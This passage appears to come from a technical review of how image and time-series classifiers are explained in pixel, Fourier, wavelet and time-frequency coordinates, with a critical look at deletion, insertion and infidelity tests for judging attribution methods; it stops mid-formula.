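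On the percentage scale, every deletion curve starts at the intact recording and ends at silence. Removing one per cent also deletes about as many numbers in frequency as in time, because each frequency carries both an amplitude and a phase. But the same percentage can remove different amounts of sound. Many of the 8,000 time points are padding that is already zero, so removing them does nothing, whereas removing one strong frequency changes the whole recording. Deletion also makes the recordings unnatural, and Vielhaben and colleagues warn that these artefacts may differ between domains and that the curves therefore can't accurately compare how informative the domains are. They put more weight on the early parts of the curves, where there are fewer artefacts and where deletions in frequency and time-frequency changed the output fastest.

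### Random and learned masks

Brüsch and colleagues ran a similar comparison on AudioMNIST and found that the ranking depended much more on the domain. They removed the top 5 to 50 per cent of features, so lower scores are better. In the time domain, their method reduces to RISE, an existing method that applies random masks to the raw input.

| Task | Method | Time | Frequency | Time-frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
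| Digit | Integrated gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 |
| Digit | LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 |
| Digit | RISE or FreqRISE | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 |
| Sex | Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Sex | LRP | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| Sex | RISE or FreqRISE | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

When classifying digits, random masking was the worst method in the time domain and the best in the other two domains. When classifying speaker sex, a different method did best in each domain, though some of the differences were tiny. Brüsch and colleagues suggest that FreqRISE works best where the relevant information is sparse.

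Differences in resolution may also have contributed. RISE's time masks used a grid of 200 cells, each covering 40 readings, so RISE could not easily pick out single time points as its competitors could. In the time-frequency domain, FreqRISE used heavily overlapping windows while the other two methods used non-overlapping ones, so their maps were divided into different cells.

FreqRISE zeroes individual frequencies, which can create sounds that were not in the recording. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a recording of a man saying "one". Keeping only the components between 124 and 130 Hz produced ripples that a conventional filter did not. FLEXtime therefore uses a bank of conventional filters to split the signal into bands. It then learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each band by gradient descent, to preserve the prediction while keeping as few bands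 as possible.

The evaluation kept each method's top 10 per cent of frequencies and measured the probability of the true class. On spoken digits, FLEXtime reached 0.907, against 0.858 for FreqRISE, 0.604 for integrated gradients and 0.207 for a random choice. The test was much less informative on heartbeats, where a random choice reached 0.811 and integrated gradients only 0.715. FLEXtime had the best average rank over six tasks, but its developers had tuned its settings on this score, using validation data.

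The test may also give lower scores to readable maps. A smoother version of FLEXtime gave clearer maps of brain activity during sleep, but its score fell from 0.746 to 0.724. Brüsch and colleagues attribute this to the test ranking frequencies one by one, which they think likely raises the scores of sharp maps. FLEXtime's lead therefore applies to frequency maps scored with a frequency test, and the comparison did not include methods that learn masks over time points.

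Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, extend learned masks to the short-time Fourier transform and two wavelet transforms. Their method, XACT, learns a weight for each coefficient. It rewards sparse, smooth masks and can also penalise weight on coefficients with almost no energy.

Frehr and colleagues' test with a known answer uses telephone keypad tones. Each signal contains two frequencies in one of ten time frames, plus up to four distracting frequencies and noise. The two highest-scoring cells were right 97.0 per cent of the time for XACT, 93.3 for FreqRISE and 83.6 for LRP. They built the signals in the same grid of frequencies and time frames in which they scored the maps, so this test also uses a matching basis.

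Frehr and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on real recordings of spoken digits and sleep, removing or restoring each transform's own coefficients. FreqRISE did best on both tests in all three transforms on both datasets, so its lead there did not depend on one choice of coordinates. It may still not be the best explanation. They point out that its procedure is closely related to the insertion test, as both keep some features and record the output. On the sleep data, restoring FreqRISE's top features raised the average probability of the true class to 0.95, although the classifier was only 80 per cent accurate. The selected features must therefore have pushed some wrong predictions towards the right answer, which an explanation of the original predictions should not do.

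Frehr and colleagues also report entropy as a percentage of its maximum because their transforms have different numbers of coefficients. This corrects the earlier comparison for the number of coefficients, but not for differences in signal energy or artefacts.

### Integrated gradients in other domains

In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) generalise integrated gradients to any invertible, differentiable transform. Their method, cross-domain integrated gradients, first released in 2025, follows a straight line from the transformed reference to the transformed input. For complex coordinates such as Fourier components, it adds the contributions of the real and imaginary parts. The scores still sum to the change in the model's output. Other transforms can separate a signal into a trend and a seasonal cycle, or into statistically independent sources.

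Kechris and colleagues show that, for the Fourier transform, the method is equivalent to putting a virtual inspection layer on ordinary integrated gradients. Their derivation divides by the distance between signal and reference at each time point, so it does not cover points where the two are equal, like the black pixels in the previous section. When a signal has such points, the two methods may give individual frequencies different scores, which could matter for recordings padded with silence.

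Their most striking result came from a model that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. They deleted the 3.125 per cent of features ranked highest in each map, which were frequencies in one map and time points in the other. Deleting the top frequencies changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, compared with 10.13 for the top time points and 8.53 for randomly chosen frequencies. In the insertion test, restoring the top frequencies brought the estimate to within 37.98 beats per minute of the original, compared with 94.58 for the top time points.

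This is good evidence that the frequency map picks out influential frequencies, but weaker evidence that it is more faithful than the time map. A clean pulse signal consists largely of two oscillations, one at the heart rate and one at twice that rate. Deleting both removes most of the signal, while deleting a comparably small set of time points could not. A stricter control would delete the strongest frequencies in the signal, chosen without reference to the model. The experiment also lacked a random control for time points.

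The AudioMNIST comparison by Kechris and colleagues shows how much the set-up can matter. In frequency, cross-domain integrated gradients scored 0.19 on digit deletion (lower is better), while integrated gradients with an inspection layer scored 0.252, although the two should be essentially the same method. The second score came from a version of the FreqRISE paper, so the gap probably reflects differences in implementation or in the trained model. It is larger than the gap between LRP (0.205) and FreqRISE (0.160).

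No domain scored best on every dataset. On five other datasets, Kechris and colleagues removed features in order of importance and added up how much the prediction changed, so higher scores are better. They included the cepstrum, which is computed from the logarithm of the Fourier transform. When averages replaced the removed features, the cepstrum scored 1.183 on a set of movement recordings and the Fourier transform scored 0.207. On sensor data from semiconductor manufacturing, the Fourier transform scored 0.772 and the cepstrum 0.244. The scores also depended on the replacement value. On the movement data, using zeros instead of averages raised the Fourier score to 0.624, from well below TIMING, a time-domain variant of integrated gradients, to roughly level with it.

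### One set of concepts shown in several domains

*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) groups a network's internal activations at individual time steps into clusters, which it treats as concepts. It then computes a score for how strongly each concept is present and traces that score's gradient back to the input. A virtual inspection layer can convert this gradient to another domain, such as frequency. Because CENDRe forms the clusters before a transform is chosen, the time and frequency maps show the same concept.

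Holzapfel and colleagues tested CENDRe on signals containing squares, circles and triangles, and scored those concepts in the time domain. One measure was the share of a concept's mask that fell inside the correct region. When the task was to detect a circle, CENDRe averaged 0.731 on this measure, while ECLAD-ts, an earlier method restricted to the time domain, averaged 0.824. CENDRe did better at giving high importance to the relevant concepts.

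For signals whose classes differed in narrow frequency bands, CENDRe's concepts received frequency scores close to those for shapes. This shows that CENDRe can recover known bands, but there is no comparison with the rival methods, which cannot produce frequency maps.

CENDRe was also applied to vibration recordings from machine bearings. One concept had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz at one of the two sensors, and most concepts appeared mainly in one type of fault. Engineers can check such a frequency band against what they know about the machine, but these recordings have no ground truth for what the network uses.

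The clearest comparison shows two concepts from one network under four transforms. The correct frequency band was 70 to 75 Hz for the first concept and 170 to 175 Hz for the second. Neither had a recognisable pattern in the time domain. The Fourier transform showed the first as a sharp peak but spread the second over a wide range. The short-time Fourier transform placed the second in the right band and showed that it was active only at isolated moments. A wavelet transform recovered the same timing, but its highest band, 100 to 200 Hz, was too wide to identify the frequency. An analyst who saw only one of these maps could describe the second concept as a broad mixture of frequencies, a brief high tone or a burst somewhere above 100 Hz, depending on the transform.

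## Image classifiers explained in pixels, wavelets and Fourier components

A heat map for an image classifier usually marks pixels, which shows where in the image the evidence for the classification is. If the map highlights a fox's ear, the evidence could be the texture of the fur or the outline of the ear. Wavelets separate the two, because each wavelet coefficient describes a pattern of a certain size at a certain place.

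### A small Haar example

The Haar transform, the simplest wavelet transform, works on blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block is $a, b$ and the bottom row is $c, d$, the transform replaces them with

$$\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad \frac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad \frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad \frac{a-b-c+d}{2}.$$

The first number is twice the block's average brightness. The other three measure the difference between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals. A 2×2 block with 5s on the left and 1s on the right becomes (6, 4, 0, 0), where the 4 records a vertical edge.

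The transform then collects the first number from each block into an image half as wide and half as high, and repeats the procedure on that image. The first round captures details one to two pixels across, the second captures details two to four pixels across, and so on. Each comparison therefore has a position, a scale and an orientation.

Removing a coefficient is quite different from removing a pixel. If we set the coefficient of 4 to zero, all four pixels become 3, so the edge disappears and the average brightness stays the same. If we set the top left pixel to zero, the new black dot changes all four coefficients, which become (3.5, 1.5, −2.5, −2.5).

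### The Wavelet Attribution Method

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, score wavelet coefficients with the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM). They put the inverse transform $\mathcal W^{-1}$ in front of the classifier, as others did for audio, and differentiate the class score $f_c$ with respect to the coefficients $z$. The simplest version of the score is

$$\left|\frac{\partial f_c(\mathcal W^{-1}(z))}{\partial z}\right|.$$

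The Haar transform is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so the wavelet gradient is the Haar transform of the pixel gradient. If the pixel gradients in a block are 1 on the left and −1 on the right, the wavelet gradient is (0, 2, 0, 0), so the model responds to a vertical edge. If all four pixel gradients are 1, the wavelet gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0), so the model responds to brightness. A pixel map of absolute gradients shows four 1s in both cases, because the information about scale is in the signs of the pixel gradient and taking absolute values discards it.

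WAM has two refinements. One averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does for pixels. The other applies integrated gradients to the wavelet coefficients. If the reference is zero in both domains, this version averages the same gradients as integrated gradients on pixels, and the scores have the same total, as with any linear change of coordinates. Kasmi and colleagues say this total is guaranteed only for smooth wavelets, which would exclude Haar. The restriction seems unnecessary, since the inverse transform of a digital image is linear in the coefficients for any wavelet.

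### What the scales add

WAM also indicates which scales matter in each part of an image. In one photograph of an elephant, it highlighted the trunk and ears, and attributed their importance to fine texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges. A pixel map would have marked the same regions without separating these three kinds of evidence.

A classifier of aerial photographs recognised a solar panel in one image but missed the same panel in a less noisy one. The wavelet map suggested that the classifier had relied on noise at the finest scale, which the second image lacked. One could test this explanation by adding such noise to the second image and checking whether the classifier then recognises the panel.

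Kasmi and colleagues also added up the importance at each scale over 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary network relied more on fine scales than three networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs. Earlier studies had reached the same conclusion by filtering out Fourier frequencies, so this finding does not depend on wavelets.

The share of importance at each scale is harder to interpret for a single model. The integrated version multiplies each gradient by its coefficient, and coarse coefficients tend to be large in photographs regardless of the model. When Kasmi and colleagues gradually replaced a network's trained weights with its initial ones, the integrated map changed less than the smoothed one. They attribute this to a preference for low frequencies even in random networks, but multiplying by the coefficients could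 have the same effect. Comparing several models on the same images is safer because the coefficients are the same for all of them.

Kasmi and colleagues do not directly compare WAM's map, with its scales combined, to pixel maps. The nearest evidence is a pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the labelled object. With a ResNet, the smoothed version of WAM was right for 60.6 per cent of images, compared with 47.6 per cent for Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a network's late layers, and 42.9 per cent for SmoothGrad. The highest points of WAM and Grad-CAM must therefore have been in different places for at least 13 per cent of the images. WAM's maps fit the labels better, but the labels only record where the object is, and a model may use something else to classify the image.

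### Deletion and insertion scores

Kasmi and colleagues define deletion and insertion for WAM on wavelet coefficients, with zero as the replacement value. They do not state what they removed for the pixel methods. The original test removes pixels, so they probably tested each method in its own coordinates.

The table gives their results on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each cell shows the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

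| Method | ResNet | ConvNeXt | EfficientNet | DeiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAM, integrated | 0.422 / 0.078 | 0.557 / 0.198 | 0.419 / 0.049 | 0.492 / 0.072 |
| WAM, smoothed | 0.557 / 0.119 | 0.606 / 0.272 | 0.447 / 0.097 | 0.546 / 0.123 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.087 / 0.087 | 0.305 / 0.304 | 0.113 / 0.113 | 0.095 / 0.092 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.106 / 0.083 | 0.253 / 0.253 | 0.129 / 0.119 | 0.108 / 0.104 |
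| Grad-CAM | 0.413 / 0.279 | 0.495 / 0.423 | 0.364 / 0.303 | 0.352 / 0.190 |

The smoothed version was best at insertion for every model, and the integrated version was best at deletion. Kasmi and colleagues define faithfulness as insertion minus deletion. By this measure, the integrated version scored between 0.344 and 0.420, while integrated gradients on pixels scored at most 0.003. The two methods use essentially the same gradients, so the gap must come from the coordinates in which they assign their scores, the coordinates of the test, or both.

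Integrated gradients may be unable to score well on the pixel test, because its maps are speckled and scattering black dots over a photograph could ruin the prediction whichever pixels they cover. Grad-CAM, which marks smooth regions, did much better at insertion.

WAM did not lead on a third measure, μ-Fidelity, which sets random groups of features to the replacement value and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of each group's attribution scores. Integrated gradients scored 0.219 to 0.241 across the four models, compared with 0.165 to 0.182 for integrated WAM and 0.208 to 0.216 for smoothed WAM. If Kasmi and colleagues perturbed wavelet coefficients here too, WAM scored lower than integrated gradients even when the test used the same basis as WAM's explanations.

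The results outside photography were also mixed. On two sets of 3D medical scans, with three architectures each, a version of WAM had the best faithfulness score in three of the six combinations. On recordings of city sounds, both versions scored about −0.08, while integrated gradients scored 0.151.

Another result casts some doubt on the evaluation. Kasmi and colleagues repeated it with three families of wavelets, and the scores for images and volumes were identical to eight decimal places. They explain that the reconstructed image is the same for every family. That is true of the complete image, but removing the top tenth of the Haar coefficients should leave a different picture from removing the top tenth of the coefficients for smoother wavelets. The attribution scores should also differ, and the published maps do look different. The wavelet setting may not have taken effect in the scoring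 code.

### An earlier map scored in both domains

*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM) and tested it in both wavelets and pixels. WCAM lays a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the wavelet transform of an image, varies the strength of the cells, and runs the classifier on each altered image. This takes 6,288 runs with the recommended settings and uses no gradients. A cell's score is the share of the variation in the classifier's output that involves that cell, including its interactions with other cells. Adding up the scores at each location over all scales gives a pixel map.

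Kasmi and colleagues describe the wavelet map as state of the art on deletion and the summed map as "in line with existing methods". Their figures, from 100 ImageNet images, are more mixed. The table again gives insertion first, then deletion. They took their way of estimating the scores from Sobol, the pixel method.

| Map | VGG16 | ResNet50 | MobileNet | EfficientNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
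| WCAM, wavelets | 0.150 / 0.107 | 0.460 / 0.017 | 0.161 / 0.098 | 0.737 / 0.020 |
| WCAM, summed over scales | 0.331 / 0.178 | 0.440 / 0.221 | 0.326 / 0.173 | 0.316 / 0.185 |
| Sobol, pixels | 0.377 / 0.110 | 0.428 / 0.144 | 0.351 / 0.097 | 0.294 / 0.101 |

The wavelet map had the best deletion score for ResNet50 and EfficientNet. For the other two models, integrated gradients was best by a wide margin, scoring 0.041 and 0.045. The summed map had the worst deletion score of all nine maps for every model, but it ranked third or fourth on insertion. Its μ-Fidelity was close to zero for every model, while the wavelet map scored between 0.105 and 0.197.

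The summed map may perform poorly because it loses information about scale. If a model relies on the outline of an ear but not the fur, the wavelet map can rank the outline above the fur. The summed map can only mark the ear as a whole, and a pixel test can only remove the outline and fur together.

Alternatively, WCAM may have an advantage because it is tested in the same basis used to compute its scores. It obtains those scores by weakening wavelet coefficients and recording the output, and a deletion test on wavelet coefficients does much the same thing. In the pixel test, Sobol has this advantage and the summed map does not. Sobol beat the summed map on deletion for all four models, but on insertion each was ahead for two models.

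These results fit both explanations, and both could be true. A test in a third set of coordinates, such as the blockwise cosine patterns used in JPEG, would help to separate them. These patterns distinguish texture from outlines, but neither map uses them. An experimenter would need a rule for converting each map into a ranking of cosine patterns. If the wavelet map still beat the pixel map, its information about scale would be useful beyond tests in wavelet coordinates.

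### Keeping a few Fourier components

A Fourier component of an image is a ripple that covers the whole picture, so it has a frequency and direction but no location. In *Fourier Feature Attribution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score these components using the gradient of the training loss. They multiply each pixel by its gradient to make a new image, take the Fourier transform of both images, and subtract each component's strength in the original from its strength in the new one.

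They then removed the lowest-scoring components and checked whether the network's top prediction changed. On ImageNet, keeping 8 per cent of the components preserved a vision transformer's prediction for 80 per cent of images. For a ResNet-50, keeping 10 per cent preserved it for 70 per cent of images. The pixel methods needed far more of their features, but Liu and colleagues tested those methods by setting pixels to zero.

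They defend this comparison by arguing that only the Fourier test removes anything, because setting a pixel to zero adds a pulse that cancels the original value, while setting a frequency to zero makes a component disappear. But an image is a sum of single-pixel images just as it is a sum of waves, and both tests subtract one term from the sum. Removing a frequency does have the practical advantage of leaving no isolated dots. Zero is also a less arbitrary baseline for frequencies, because adding a constant to every pixel changes only the zero-frequency component. These properties may make the Fourier test better behaved, but they do not put percentages of pixels and percentages of frequencies on a common scale.

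### Energy as a rival explanation

In most photographs, a few low frequencies hold most of the energy (the squared strength of the components), because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Keeping only the lowest 8 per cent of frequencies in a 224-by-224-pixel image leaves about as much detail as a 63-by-63-pixel image, which is enough to recognise many objects. A small set of components could therefore preserve many predictions even if it were chosen without using the model.

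Wavelet transforms also concentrate an image's energy in a subset of its coefficients. In an example from the MathWorks software tutorial *2-D Discrete Wavelet Analysis*, setting 49.8 per cent of the coefficients to zero preserved 99.98 per cent of the energy. This affects methods that explain a prediction by finding a small set of sufficient coefficients. CartoonX does this by learning a mask over wavelet coefficients, and ShearletX uses shearlets, which are similar but better suited to edges in many directions. Kasmi and colleagues also learned such masks and could remove up to 90 per cent of the coefficients without lowering the classification score. Some of that sparsity comes from the photographs and would appear with any competent classifier.

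As with the heart-rate model in the previous section, the obvious control is to rank components by energy alone. *Fourier Feature Attribution* reports this ranking only in a graph and calls its performance suboptimal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give numbers for a related method, Fast Fourier Correlation, in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*. They measured the network's confidence as they removed features, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and subtracted the area under the second curve from the area under the first. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs.

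| Ranking | Features removed | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast Fourier Correlation | frequencies | 6.59 | 6.76 |
| Energy alone | frequencies | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| Frequency alone | frequencies | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| Full-Grad, the best pixel method | pixels | 2.87 | 3.00 |

Ranking by energy alone accounts for 93 per cent of the method's lead over the best pixel method on ResNet-18 and 87 per cent on VGG16. Liu and colleagues argue that an energy bias cannot explain their results because their method still scores higher. That supports a small contribution from the model, but a ranking that uses no information about the model achieves most of the apparent advantage over pixel methods.

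The formula for the scores helps to explain why the two rankings are so close. The method repeatedly adjusts the image to reduce the network's loss, then compares each original Fourier component $F$ with its adjusted version $F'$:

$$A=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(F\,\overline{F'})}{|F|}-|F|.$$

Writing $F'=F+D$, where $D$ is the change, gives

$$A=|F|+\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(F\,\overline{D})}{|F|}.$$

If the adjustment changes nothing, the score equals the component's strength, which ranks components in the same order as energy. The score depends on the model only through its second term. Larger adjustments improved the method's results, which is some evidence that this term helps.

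In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified and removed up to a thousandth of the Fourier components, starting with those with the highest scores. This corrected between 25 and 28 per cent of the errors, compared with 3 per cent for random removal. Removing the components with the most energy instead of the highest scores made no significant difference.

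They also trained a network on artificial signals in which each class had its own characteristic component, hidden in noise. This component received the top score more than 90 per cent of the time, even with fairly strong noise. But it may often have been the strongest component too. Adding a stronger component unrelated to the class would show whether the method identifies the characteristic component or just the strongest one.

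On ImageNet, Fast Fourier Correlation preserved 80 per cent of the vision transformer's predictions with 4 per cent of the components, and 80 per cent of a ResNet-50's with 15 per cent. A useful baseline would be to keep the 4 or 15 per cent of components with the most energy in the same images. A stricter control would sort components into groups of nearly equal energy and frequency, then remove either the higher-scoring or the lower-scoring half of each group. If the scores contain information about the model, removing the higher-scoring halves should change more predictions than removing the lower-scoring halves. The same control would work for WAM, with wavelet coefficients grouped by magnitude and scale.

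## Deletion and insertion tests, and the methods they favour

The audio and image studies judged explanations mainly by deletion and insertion tests, and most tested each method in the coordinates it scored. A good result can mean that an explanation describes the model accurately, but it can also come from the test's settings, such as which features it removes and what it replaces them with.

### The two scores

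Let $S_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest scores, out of $d$. The deletion curve $D(k)$ is the model's output after the tester replaces the features in $S_k$. The insertion curve $I(k)$ is the output when only the features in $S_k$ keep their original values. If $f(x)$ is the original output, the normalised areas under the two curves are

$$\text{Del}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{D(k-1)+D(k)}{2f(x)},\qquad \text{Ins}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{I(k-1)+I(k)}{2f(x)}.$$

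A low deletion area and a high insertion area count as good.

Published versions of these tests differ in detail. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) stop deletion after masking 15 per cent of the pixels, because heavily altered images no longer resemble the training data. They also run deletion in reverse, starting with the lowest-scoring pixels, so the output stays high if the explanation is good. If reverse deletion runs to the end with the same replacement values as insertion, it produces the same images in the opposite order. Gevaert and colleagues compared these and other measures on eight datasets and concluded that they seem to capture different properties of an explanation.

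### A lower score without a better explanation

For $f=x_1+x_2$ at (3, 1), with zero as the replacement value, integrated gradients gives the scores (3, 1). Removing $x_1$ and then $x_2$ takes the output from 4 to 1 to 0, so the normalised curve is 1, 0.25, 0 and the area under it is 0.375. In the sum-and-difference coordinates u and v, the scores are (4, 0). Removing u takes the output to 0, so the curve is 1, 0, 0 and the area is 0.25.

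Both explanations describe the function exactly, since in either basis the scores predict the output for every set of removed features. The area is smaller in u and v only because the output depends on a single coordinate in that basis. For $f=x_1$ at the same input, the area is smaller in the original coordinates, at 0.25 compared with 0.417 in u and v.

The same holds for any function that is a sum of one-variable terms, provided no term is negative. Let $c_1\ge c_2\ge\dots\ge c_d$ be the terms' shares of the output. The k-th feature keeps contributing until the k-th step, so

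$$\text{Del}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(k-\tfrac12\right)c_k .$$

The deletion area, Del, is ½ if all shares are equal and $1/(2d)$ if one feature accounts for the whole total. The quantity $1-2\,\text{Del}$ is the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. So for a correct explanation of such a function, the deletion area measures only how unequal the contributions are.

The test can still detect mistakes within one basis. An explanation that ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ in the first example would have an area of 0.625 instead of 0.375. But a difference between areas in two bases doesn't necessarily mean that either explanation is wrong.

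### Eleven ways to replace a pixel

The replacement value can change the result even if the basis stays the same. Picard, Boissin and colleagues studied this in *Back to the Baseline*. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 images, and then varied what replaced the removed pixels. The study used 11 schemes:

- zero, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the dataset
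- uniform or Gaussian noise
- the image's own mean colour, or its removed pixels shuffled either nearby or across the whole picture
- values from a version of the image with scrambled Fourier magnitudes or scrambled phases

The ranking of methods changed so much between schemes that a researcher could choose a scheme to favour a particular method. Picard and colleagues tested a vision transformer with nine schemes and 6,000 explanations, and deletion was just as unreliable there.

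The two spectral schemes remove pixels and use a Fourier calculation only to set the replacement values, so they do not test deletion in the Fourier basis. The study therefore varies the replacement values but perturbs only in the pixel basis. Deleting frequencies could change the rankings further, or in another direction.

### What happens in a linear model

Picard and colleagues analysed a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$, to find the source of the instability. Saliency (the raw gradient) and SmoothGrad both give feature $i$ a score of $w_i$. Gradient times input and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, both give $w_ix_i$. With a zero reference, integrated gradients and RISE rank the features in the same order as $w_ix_i$, and RISE's scores are $\frac{1}{2}w_ix_i$ plus a constant.

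Their first proposition covers replacement by zero. A feature that goes in position $j$ still contributes to the output after each of the first $j-1$ removals. Apart from a constant, the outputs along the deletion curve therefore add up to

$$\sum_j (j-1)\,w_{\pi(j)}\,x_{\pi(j)},$$

where $\pi(j)$ is the j-th feature to go. The sum is smallest when the largest products go first, by the rearrangement inequality, a standard result about pairing two ordered lists. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order, so all four get the best possible score. Saliency generally does not.

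In their second proposition, the tester adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. The original value stays in the input, so each perturbed feature changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average. The best order therefore depends only on the weights, and Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal. Their proof has a sign error. Since the noise is positive on average, perturbing the features with the largest weights first raises the output and makes the deletion area as large as possible. That order would be best if the noise were negative on average. Despite this error, the best order does not depend on the inputs $x_i$, so the four methods that were optimal under zero replacement are no longer optimal in general.

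Neither proposition covers the experiments that replace pixels with noise, but the same argument extends to them. If the replacement for feature $i$ averages $r_i$, removing the feature lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ on average, and the best order ranks features by that quantity, largest first. For $f=x_1+3x_2$ at (1, 0.4), with zero as the replacement, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1.2, so $x_2$ should go first. With noise that averages 0.5, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.5 on average and removing $x_2$ raises it by 0.3, so $x_1$ should go first.

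In a linear model, $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ is the integrated-gradients score when the reference is the test's average replacement, and the formula has the same form in every basis. Integrated gradients on wavelet coefficients, with the matching reference, therefore gets the best possible score in a deletion test on those coefficients. An explanation computed from pixels can tie if it leads to the same ranking of coefficients, but it cannot do better. This same-basis advantage follows from algebra for linear models, but its size in a deep network is an empirical question.

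### Why insertion rankings look stable

For the ResNet50, changing the replacement value altered insertion rankings far less than deletion rankings, although by the same algebra both should depend on it equally. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each partly restored image was for the model. They used the distance between the model's internal representation of the image and that of the nearest training image.

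An insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of replacement values. About 80 per cent of the insertion area came from images far outside the training distribution, while 80 per cent of the deletion area came from images still close to it. Insertion seems mainly to reward methods that show the network something recognisable within a few steps, and this may depend little on the starting picture. A stable insertion ranking is weak evidence that the methods are faithful to the original prediction. Even the insertion ranking was slightly unstable for the vision transformer.

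Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as Kasmi and colleagues did for wavelets, does not solve the problem. In a test of 10 schemes and 12 methods, the ranking of methods by this difference still depended on the scheme. An earlier study had found the ranking stable, but Picard and colleagues point out that the study used only schemes that remove little information.

A good replacement should remove the information in a region without making the image unusual for the model. The standard schemes that removed more information also produced more unusual images. Some neither removed all the information nor kept the image fully normal, and the ResNet50 assigned classes with high confidence to pictures made only of replacement values.

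Filling the gap with a generative model can put the evidence back. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the tester removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that sets the classifier's second-to-last layer to zero, adjusting the image's Fourier phases while keeping the magnitudes typical. This gave a better trade-off than the standard schemes, but the search may not find the best image, and each model needs its own image.

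*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses a generative model to repaint the regions that an explanation method ranks as most important, so that they resemble the classifier's second-choice class. The test counts a success only if the prediction changes to that class. For three convolutional networks, tests that deleted, blurred or averaged pixels all ranked SmoothGrad first, while the repainting test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well in the older tests because its maps are scattered, so altering the pixels they highlight damages the whole image. But the repainting test uses patches 16 pixels wide, because the generator handles isolated pixels badly. Larger patches suit Grad-CAM's coarse maps, which may explain some of the change in ranking.

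### The circularity objection

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. A test that removes one word and records the change in the output computes the same quantity as the leave-one-out method. A high score on that test then shows that the evaluated method agrees with leave-one-out, but doesn't show that either matches the model's reasoning.

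Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem by using three tests to score three methods on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Of the methods, leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg averages over the words that a language model considers likely in its place, and HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing everything else with padding tokens. The deletion test comes from the paper that introduced HEDGE but alters text as leave-one-out does. The replacement test works much like Marg, and Ju and colleagues added a padding test to suit HEDGE. The deletion and replacement tests alter the words ranked most important, while the padding test replaces those ranked unimportant with padding tokens. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

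| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads unimportant words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Leave-one-out and Marg each won the test that resembled it, so which of the two ranks higher depends entirely on the test. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare attribution methods, because no way of altering the input is known to be the right one. That seems too strong, since HEDGE came last in both the deletion and the replacement test, and did so again when they summarised the results with a different statistic. A method that loses in several unlike tests probably has a real weakness.

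Explanation methods often overlap with the tests used to judge them. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods that all simulate the removal of features and differ partly in how they do it. Every deletion test also has to choose how to simulate removal, as do ablation tests of circuits inside a network. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) notes that the M⁴ benchmark paper acknowledges a resemblance between its perturbation tests and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs. One way to avoid this overlap is to use a network for which the correct explanation is known in advance, as *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does by setting the weights by hand.

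### Infidelity and its built-in winner

The infidelity measure makes the circularity exact. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an explanation as a list of coefficients $\Phi$ that should predict how the output changes when the input does. They draw a random perturbation $I$, subtract it from the input and average the squared error of the prediction:

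$$\text{INFD}(\Phi)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Finding the best $\Phi$ is then a least-squares problem, with the solution

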